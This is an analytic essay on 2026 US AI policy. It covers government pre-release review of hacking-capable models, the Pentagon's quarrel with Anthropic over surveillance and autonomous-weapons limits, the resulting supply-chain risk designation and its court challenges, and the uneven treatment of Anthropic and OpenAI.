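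Leading developers now expect to show the government their most capable hacking models before release, and they expect one another to do the same. This is a norm of a sort, but it doesn't settle which safeguards are good enough, only whom to consult, so competitors have nothing to copy or improve on. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, describes companies as wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it used export controls on them next. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts to judge them and were left with an "almost vibes-based system".

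### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In June the government was more cautious than two companies that wanted to press ahead. The positions had been reversed a few months earlier, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Congress, the courts and the military chain of command already decide what the armed forces may do, and on this view a supplier that adds its own conditions claims a veto over military operations that no voter gave it. The government also worried that a company able to change its model or switch it off might do so in the middle of an operation.

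The first argument is strong when the dispute is about values but weaker when it is about whether the product works. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because current models are too unreliable for them, and a manufacturer is well placed to know that. Under the phrase "any lawful purpose", the only limits on surveillance are legal ones, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read everyone's messages and draw conclusions from them. Still, the Pentagon could have settled the matter by buying from another supplier.

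The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, announcing the decision in February and formalising it in March. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson explain that the label could limit the use of Anthropic's products across federal agencies. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

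The government's two positions on Anthropic are in tension. In the Pentagon case it treated the company's power to alter a working model as a danger. In June it was angry that Anthropic would not use that power on Fable within hours. Officials could say they want a supplier to be able to intervene when the public is using a model but not when soldiers are. That is coherent, but the underlying principle is government control. Caution about AI matters only when the government thinks someone else is likely to misuse the model.

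A state can therefore be stricter than a company about misuse by foreign hackers but laxer about misuse by its own agencies, because it doesn't see itself as a threat. Neither testing institute is set up to correct this. CAISI looks for models that would help an enemy, and measuring how well a model could help the American government watch its citizens would be a strange assignment for a Commerce Department office. In 2026, the limits on that kind of harm came from a supplier's contract terms, and the government punished the supplier for insisting on them.

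Just Security reported in June that some observers suspected the quarrel also lay behind the export order, and noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models needed a licence. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the administration was worried about hacking and not only about Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic had received an order. The difference might reflect the models, the companies' conduct or a grudge. If the criteria were public, Anthropic could compare its treatment with OpenAI's and challenge any unfairness in court.
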